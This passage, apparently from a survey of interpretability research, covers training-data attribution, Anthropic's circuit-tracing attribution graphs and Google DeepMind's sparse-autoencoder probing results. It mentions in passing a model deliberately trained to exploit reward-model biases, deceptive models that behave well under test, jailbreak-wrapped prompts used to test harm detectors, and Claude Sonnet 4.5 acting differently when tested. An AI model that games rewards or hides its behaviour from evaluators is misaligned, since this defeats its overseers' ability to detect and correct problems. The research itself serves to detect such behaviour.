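Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts, then took one more training step on the top ten passages from each method. TrackStar's passages changed the probability of a generated sentence by 8.9%, about the same as random passages (8.8%), while BM25's changed it by 57.0%. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they used whole sentences, counted changes in either direction, and left out a correction that TrackStar tailors to the type of question. The missing correction is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Chang and colleagues' method still beat BM25 on the extra-step test without its curvature correction. A method's ranking therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model and the test.

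Berdoz and colleagues' own method reverses the calculation by training one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looking for the training passages on which the two copies differ most. This avoids computing gradients for the training data, but both copies have to be run on the whole corpus again for every new question. By the rule of thumb above, each run through the corpus with both copies takes about two-thirds as much computation as a gradient pass.

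### Attribution through activations

Two methods from 2026 use activations, which are much smaller than gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence formula but replaces the log-probability of one reply with the strength of a concept in the activations. The concept can be a probe direction or a sparse autoencoder feature. A researcher can then search for the data that made a model more "evil" in general, rather than the data behind one evil reply.

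This version is no faster. For 1,000 training examples it took 1,170 seconds, and ordinary influence functions took 1,161. Kowal and colleagues save time by approximating it. Their first approximation, Projection Difference, ignores the curvature and how changes in the weights alter the activations. It roughly compares the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would have given anyway, measured along the concept's direction. It took 142 seconds. The second, Vector Filter, also leaves out the model's own answer and only measures how strongly the training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than influence functions. Vector Filter can give a high score to an example that matches what the model already does, although training on that example would change little.

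Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, removed the examples each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned again. For the "evil" trait in the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The approximations, which take less compute, were about as good as influence functions in many cases.

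In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of groups of training examples, then use those estimates to infer the influence of individual examples. They assign the examples to overlapping groups and learn a small adjustment for each group that imitates the effect of training on that group. To explain an output, they apply each adjustment and record how much the prediction changes. They then look for a short list of examples that would account for all the changes. Their largest experiment used 1,000 groups to cover about 11.4 million examples. They report better accuracy on pretraining data than the strongest competing methods, at over 12 times the speed.

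STRIDE depends on only a few examples having much influence on any one output. Its mathematical guarantee suggests that 1,000 groups are enough for about 50 important examples. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in their datasets. But in Anthropic's 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages, or 114,000 of 11.4 million, accounted for only about half of the positive influence or less. Grosse and colleagues suspected that their figure understated the concentration, but the gap between 50 examples and 114,000 is still very wide.

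### Testing without retraining

The surest way to check an attribution is to remove the examples and retrain the model, but this takes too much compute except for small models or fine-tuning.

| Work | Largest setting | How the researchers checked the results |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters, part of the pretraining data | Agreement with the modified counterfactual, at up to 810 million parameters |
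| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | Removal and retraining, on small models only |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | One more training step on the passages found |
| Berdoz and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, 230 million tokens | One more training step, plus removal and retraining for four outputs |
| Kowal and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning data | Removal and repeated fine-tuning |
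| Dagli and colleagues | About 11.4 million training examples | Predictions for models trained on subsets of the data |

All the checks that involve retraining have been much smaller in scale than the pretraining of a frontier model. A laboratory that ran attribution on its best model would get a ranked list of training examples, with no affordable way to find out how much of it was right. Circuit researchers can at least suppress a feature and see the effect within minutes.

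### Why the programme has stayed small

Anthropic's 2023 study did not come from a large permanent team. In his December talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said he had done the work as a visiting researcher with two of his students, while an Anthropic colleague built the core infrastructure. Most of the later methods came from universities and non-profit groups. Google DeepMind's paper had five authors, and the first was a student researcher. No system card or incident analysis published by a frontier laboratory in 2025 or 2026 appears to report an influence-function result.

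Training-data attribution has stayed a small programme partly because of its cost. Saved gradients can be used to answer many questions, but only about the model that produced them. A laboratory that releases several models a year would need a new pass through the data for each one, using computation that could go to training. Without a reliable test at that scale, the laboratory would also struggle to show that the money was well spent.

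Attribution also carries legal and commercial risks. An attribution result is a list of passages from the training set, so publishing it reveals some of what the company used. Grosse and colleagues printed part of the science-fiction scene at the top of the shutdown list, which features Hal, Dr Chandra and Curnow, characters in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. A company facing copyright claims has good reason not to publish more lists like that. Choe and colleagues propose attribution as a way to credit or pay the people whose work a model learned from, so a reliable method could help claimants work out what they are owed. Training sets may also contain personal information, and companies treat their selection of data as a trade secret. These risks help explain why laboratories publish so little attribution work, but they wouldn't stop a company from using the methods internally.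 Most outsiders can't do the work themselves because they don't have the data.

Cheaper substitutes are probably a more important reason why labs do little of this work even in private. In a data ablation, researchers add or remove a type of data they suspect of causing a behaviour and train again, often with a small model, as Hu and colleagues did in their reward-hacking experiment. This gives direct causal evidence, which an influence score does not. When nobody knows which examples to suspect, activation-based screening can rank a whole dataset for a chosen behaviour, as Vector Filter does and as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's preference data. For finding where a claim came from, Chang and colleagues' results favour a keyword search.

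### The case for doing more

Supporters of attribution can reply that the cost argument applies mainly to pretraining. Post-training strongly influences how an assistant behaves and uses much less data. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, ranking the 378,341 preference pairs that Xiao and Aranguri searched would take about five days with influence functions and six hours with Vector Filter, if the examples were similar in length. Either would be a minor expense for a frontier laboratory, which also has the data and can afford to repeat the fine-tuning to check the result.

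The substitutes are also limited, because an ablation can only test data that someone already suspects, and a screen can only find data that resembles the chosen concept. Influence functions can find data with no obvious connection to the behaviour, such as the desert survival story in the shutdown list. Finding the responsible data also lets a developer remove the cause before training the next model, while a monitor has to keep catching the same behaviour. The results also seem to become easier to interpret as models improve. Grosse and colleagues found more meaningful passages with larger models, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the relevant fact as models grew and trained for longer.

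This is a good argument for using attribution on fine-tuning data, and laboratories may already be doing so privately, since knowing which examples help or harm a model is commercially useful. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training attempts and where attribution did poorly in Nautiyal's small experiment. The case for the methods that need more computation would be much stronger if a laboratory published an example of using them to find the cause of a real failure after a keyword search and an activation screen had both missed it.

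## 2025: Anthropic traces circuits with attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a list of the concepts a model represents at one layer, but didn't show how one concept leads to the next. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing those steps. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and tested it mainly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

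### Replacing the MLP layers

A model's MLP layers are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in place of the MLP's neurons.

In a per-layer transcoder, the features at one layer rebuild only that layer's MLP output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), they also contribute to the output of every later MLP. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the CLT computes the strengths of that layer's features, aₖ, and an estimate of the MLP's output, ŷₖ:

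- aₖ = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) xₖ), where JumpReLU sets any number below a learned threshold to zero.
- ŷₖ = W_dec(1→k) a₁ + W_dec(2→k) a₂ + … + W_dec(k→k) aₖ, which adds up the contributions from layer k and all the layers before it.

Training reduces the squared error of these estimates, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is λ tanh(c‖d‖a), where a is the feature's strength, λ and c are constants, and d is a vector made by joining the directions in which the feature writes to each layer.

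Anthropic let features in its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write across layers because models often strengthen the same concept across successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced the chain to a few features in layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

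The shorter paths require many more weights. In a model with L layers that contain an MLP, the features at the first of these layers need L sets of decoder weights, those at the second need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. Per-layer transcoders need only L. Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so L is 17 and the totals are 153 sets and 17, or nine times as many.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on a billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At six operations per weight per token, that implies about 63 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model has. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and 3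 billion tokens, they estimated 3,844 hours. That is about four times the computation that Grosse and colleagues' method needs to scan 5 billion tokens with a 52-billion-parameter model, but a laboratory trains a CLT only once for each model and can then use it on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of training computation, CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders because they needed fewer features.

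### From a prompt to a graph

The replacement model uses the CLT in place of every MLP. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and even the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on harder prompts. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which it rescales activations between layers), and hold both fixed. At each layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that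 the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

When attention and normalisation are held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear and equals the source feature's activation times a connection weight. The weight is a sum over every path from the source's output directions to the target's input direction, whether along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. A feature's value before the threshold is the sum of all the direct effects on it.

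Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "capital" feature with strength 2 and weight 0.5, and an error term that contributes 1. The inputs are 2, 1 and 1, so the feature's value before the threshold is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The pruning algorithm makes this calculation for every path, ignoring the signs of the effects. It keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the arrows. Hundreds of nodes may still be left, so analysts group similar features by hand and label the groups.

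The graph describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The analyst usually sets a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, holds the MLP outputs at the resulting values up to a chosen layer, and lets the later layers run. This set-up forces some direct effects, so the informative results are the knock-on effects on later features and on the model's answer.

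Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also made identical changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they agreed much less after further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for the next step than for a long chain of steps.

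### A state capital and a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association or worked out the state first, and the attribution graph contained paths for both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", and another path ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

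When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model answered with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, though it does not show how much the shortcut contributes. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

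In the second case, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in that line.

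The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often rewriting the whole line to fit. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

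### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic selected these cases from its successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One of the main gaps in attribution graphs is that they don't explain why a model attends to particular tokens. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show why the model attended to that option.

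Error terms can hide just as much. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers use unusual text and a CLT copies the model less accurately on text unlike its training data.

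Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all of them. A mechanism that looks specific to one prompt may therefore be part of a general one. The graphs also show only active features, but a model's behavior may depend on a feature being suppressed. In Haiku, for example, features for a familiar name suppress the features that make the model decline to answer.

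When an attribution graph is readable, a trained analyst can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. But each graph explains only one token, and a coding agent can write thousands of tokens in a single task.

### Amodei's argument and the 2027 target

Circuit tracing takes a lot of effort per answer, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a safety reason for investing in it in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Behavioural tests would not reliably reveal this, because a deceptive model would behave well under test, so researchers would need to look inside the model. His long-term aim was a "brain scan" that would find a wide range of problems before release. Developers would scan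 a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

Lindsey and colleagues give a harmless example of why a model's own account of its reasoning may not be enough. Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

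They also studied a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, including unrelated ones. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model replied "Chocolate", which matched one of the biases. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", although the graph showed that most of the support for "Chocolate" came from other recipe features. Amodei wanted this kind of check, but here the researchers already knew what the model had learned.

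Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. He described a race between interpretability and AI progress, because he thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay does not define which problems count or how often a method must find them, so outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether the company has succeeded. The finding that attribution graphs gave insight into a quarter of prompts does not measure how often they detect problems.

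The technical papers are more cautious. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. They consider CLTs a stepping stone and think Anthropic will quite likely move to significantly different methods. They defend the approach mainly as a way to find mechanisms that nobody would have guessed, much as Templeton and colleagues had argued for dictionaries over probes. If the dangerous mechanisms are hard to guess, that advantage could justify a method that often fails, though the failures would matter just as much.

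A month after the essay, Anthropic was releasing its tools, and it repeated Amodei's warning that understanding of AI lagged far behind progress in its capabilities.

### Public tools and a joint replication

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 29 May 2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research added the graphs to its website, Neuronpedia. The first release covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It used per-layer transcoders, which for Gemma came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, so outsiders could try the method without paying to train a CLT. The library later added support for CLTs and for Qwen3 4B.

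Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then pooled results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. On Gemma 2 2B, the graphs again showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of weights, but the difference was not dramatic. By the time they wrote, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

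As part of the replication, Goodfire also studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features favoured larger numbers, as expected, but another favoured even numbers after an odd one, which does not help with the task. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition contain lookup tables for particular digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders can break up such geometric structures because they are trained to predict outputs, not to preserve geometry. In many graphs, error terms still blocked the important paths.

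### Deep computations that look shallow

A CLT can predict every MLP output correctly and still misrepresent the steps the model uses to compute them. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this risk in the Copenhagen example, where the per-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not. Other researchers later tested the problem on a network small enough that they knew which steps it used.

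They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. For a and b, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other does the same with a and b swapped, so one of them outputs 1 if a and b differ. The neurons for c and d work the same way. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with zero. It therefore outputs 1 only if the inputs differ within each pair, and the network cannot compute the answer without this neuron.

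The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reproduced every output, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the inputs that make the formula true, and the other four detected that one of the pairs matched. Together they wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. An analyst who trusted the CLT would conclude that the network needs only one step.

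The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with a direction of length 1 in each. Joined together, the four directions have a length of √4 = 2, which is the value the penalty uses before the tanh is applied. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total of 4. The tanh flattens large values, so the extra directions add even less to the penalty. Once an early feature is active, training can therefore reduce the penalty by using it in place of later ones.

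The same researchers looked for signs of this in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B predicting the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Using per-layer transcoders, they found a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing it had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the feature was not specific to memorised text. They found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

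The toy result is conclusive about that network, but how often the problem occurs elsewhere is less clear. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs and may be impossible for most of what a language model does. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the CLT could be right about it. One objection to the toy experiment is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. A stronger test would compare the models on inputs outside the original 16.

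One possible fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. This would remove the advantage of writing to many layers at once, but one researcher who tried it informally on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder sets from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates sparsity dynamically across layers. This addresses where features are active, but would not by itself stop an early feature from replacing a later one.

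Per-layer transcoders also have limitations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six of them for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and measured how closely their response to small changes in the input matched that of the real MLP. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Almost all of their score came from features that closely resembled single neurons. The model's neurons may therefore be a better starting point, at least for this purpose, and using them requires no extra training.

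### Attention, larger models and automatic reading

Attention remains difficult to explain because where the model attends depends on comparing two positions in the text. An explanation therefore has to attribute attention to pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features at each position, a single attention head has about 55,000 possible pairs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention an extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when they wrote.

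Researchers outside Anthropic have applied the method to larger open models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time. The match rate in Anthropic's test was only 50%, but that test used varied text and left out the easy cases, while the prompts here came from the tasks under study. A replacement model can evidently be adequate for one task and poor in general, so researchers need to check it on the behaviour they want to explain.

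*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested many CLT features by removing them one at a time and found that most removals had no effect on the output. On average, only about 185 features per circuit analysis had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. Other features can apparently compensate for the missing one, so a feature may still matter even if removing it alone changes nothing. Gradient-based methods ranked features better.

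Automation could reduce the hours that analysts spend on each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five variations with the same structure but different content. How features respond to the variations helps show what they represent. *ADAG* (2026) fully automates grouping the parts of a graph and describing what drives each group and how it affects the output. In a test on questions about state capitals, it produced a group labelled "Dallas Texas". Researchers had already worked out that circuit by hand, so the result could be checked, but this is an easier test than a behaviour that nobody has yet explained.

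## 2025: Google DeepMind cuts back sparse-autoencoder research

In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would do less research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had spent much of 2024 improving its SAEs' sparsity and reconstruction scores, but those scores did not measure whether the features were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore compared SAEs with a standard method on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that was hard without them.

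### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful user prompts, even in forms absent from the detector's training data (out of distribution). The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The team made the task harder by putting some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's refusal training. It also built harmless tasks from alarming text, such as counting its words. A detector that reacted only to alarming vocabulary would get these prompts wrong.

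| | Training data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Harmless tasks built on alarming text | Counting its words; ignoring it as one item in a list | Repeating it in capitals; finding synonyms |

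The standard method, a dense linear probe, weights every number in the activation *x* to compute the score *w*·*x* + *b*. The alternative, a sparse probe, runs *x* through the SAE and computes *v*₁*f*₁ + … + *v*ₖ*f*ₖ + *b* from only *k* of its features, with *k* between 1 and 50. The team chose the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Choosing them by a regression that penalises extra features gave similar results.

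The dense probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single-feature probes did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same type, but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set.

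Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAEs did worse because they had been trained on ordinary text, without the model's chat replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new ones on chat data from scratch worked about as well.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts, this probe scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. On familiar prompts, the difference was less than 0.003. The SAEs had therefore discarded some information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, so choosing features better could not have fixed the whole problem.

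Because the dense probe scored nearly perfectly, the task could expose a weakness in SAEs but left almost no room for them to show better accuracy.

### Why the team had expected the reverse

Smith and colleagues had not expected SAE-based probes to beat a dense probe on familiar data, because the dense probe learns directly from labelled examples, but they thought SAE-based probes might do better on data unlike the training data. Both types of probe had enough data to ignore random noise, but they could still learn spurious correlations (patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere) instead of the real signs of harmful intent.

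The team assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a feature or a small group of features for each. A probe limited to a few features would then pick out those concepts, while a dense probe would be free to use any faint pattern in the activations. The team offered four reasons why this might have been wrong:

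- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Its definition may also depend on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that dense probes generalised so well.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary features.
- Spurious patterns may have features as clean as those for the real signs, so limiting the number of features would not favour the real ones.

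The team guessed that several of these possibilities were true, but the experiment could not distinguish between them. Better training might fix distorted or missing features, but it would not help if the concept has no short description in the model's terms. The team later became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win.

One reader objected that the comparison started from a human definition of harm, whereas SAEs are appealing because they might find the concepts a model really uses. The model's concept of harm could differ slightly from the benchmark's. The reader suggested testing whether features predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. The objection is fair if the experiment is treated as a test of SAEs' scientific value. It matters less to a company that wants to catch harmful requests, because the company needs to detect what it defines as harmful.

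SAEs did help the team find flaws in its dataset. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team checked the data and found questions only in the harmless set, because all the harmful examples were instructions. It removed this and other accidental formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the dense probe as well. The published result therefore somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

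### The parallel evidence and the decision

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other projects with similar findings, above all *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely did better. They had an advantage when many labels were wrong, and possibly when there was little data. They did best on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature. Kantamneni and colleagues also found spurious patterns without an SAE, by running a dense probe over ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest.

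This evidence is broader than the harmful-intent experiment but not fully independent, since two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on that Google DeepMind experiment. Other groups had reported poor results for SAEs in steering and in removing knowledge from a model, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. But Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's highest value across the prompt, which helps when the relevant information is scattered. The same step made little difference for harmful intent, perhaps because Gemma gathers that information at the end of the user's turn.

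The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained failures, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on SAEs' main problems. It planned to compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and try to interpret reasoning models. It thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs. It was also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders, the type of tool Anthropic was using for attribution graphs.

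In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. But he had always treated SAEs as a rough way to group activations, and thought that rough understanding could still be useful where no data can isolate the mechanism of interest. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the available data, so nobody can label examples to train a probe to tell them apart. Another participant replied that researchers could usually create the necessary data with enough effort. Much of the disagreement about SAEs is over whether such data can be created, because a supervised probe is the better tool whenever suitable labels exist.

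### SAEs against random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned the scores that researchers had used to improve SAEs. They first built artificial activations from known features, combining about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

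When all the artificial features were equally common, the design OpenAI had used, which keeps the *k* largest values, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, including the thresholded one behind Gemma Scope, recovered almost none, yet their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the design OpenAI had used recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the most frequent features and missed almost all the rest. This is a particular concern for safety because the features that matter there may seldom be active. Unlike concepts in real text, however, the artificial features occurred independently of one another.

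Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

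These figures make the SAEs look more random than they were. The close matches came mostly from a version in which each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which let training determine as much as 36% of its squared length. The encoder could also learn freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and fact editing got worse. Concept detection still held up, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain a few that match any given concept by chance.

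Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. The results support Google DeepMind's complaint that it had spent 2024 improving numbers whose meaning was unclear.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025 the team turned this complaint into a general strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work. It said that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, and that it had learned much more from trying to use them.

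Under this strategy, researchers start with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, such as finding hidden aims in future systems. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. For hidden aims, one group could train a model to pursue a secret aim while another group tries to discover it. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress on the real goal. It recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then making a prediction that an experiment can test.

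Researchers should then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, and develop more complex ones only if these fail. The team's main example, described in a later section, was Anthropic's use of a simple steering direction to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from acting differently when it is being tested.

The team gave technical reasons for abandoning the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Larger SAEs still leave large errors. When an experimenter disables one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models also increasingly reach their answers through long written reasoning and repeated tool use, while most interpretability methods explain a single step. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years and gave extra weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. Amodei had also argued from short timelines,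 but he used them to justify more investment in an ambitious "brain scan". He and the team disagree mainly on whether safety requires such a thorough understanding and how likely researchers are to achieve it in time.

Whether a method counts as simple depends partly on the tools a laboratory already has. The team wrote that anyone with trained cross-layer transcoders and an easy way to draw attribution graphs should treat those graphs as a standard tool. Anthropic already had both, so it could follow the same rule and still use circuit analysis more often.

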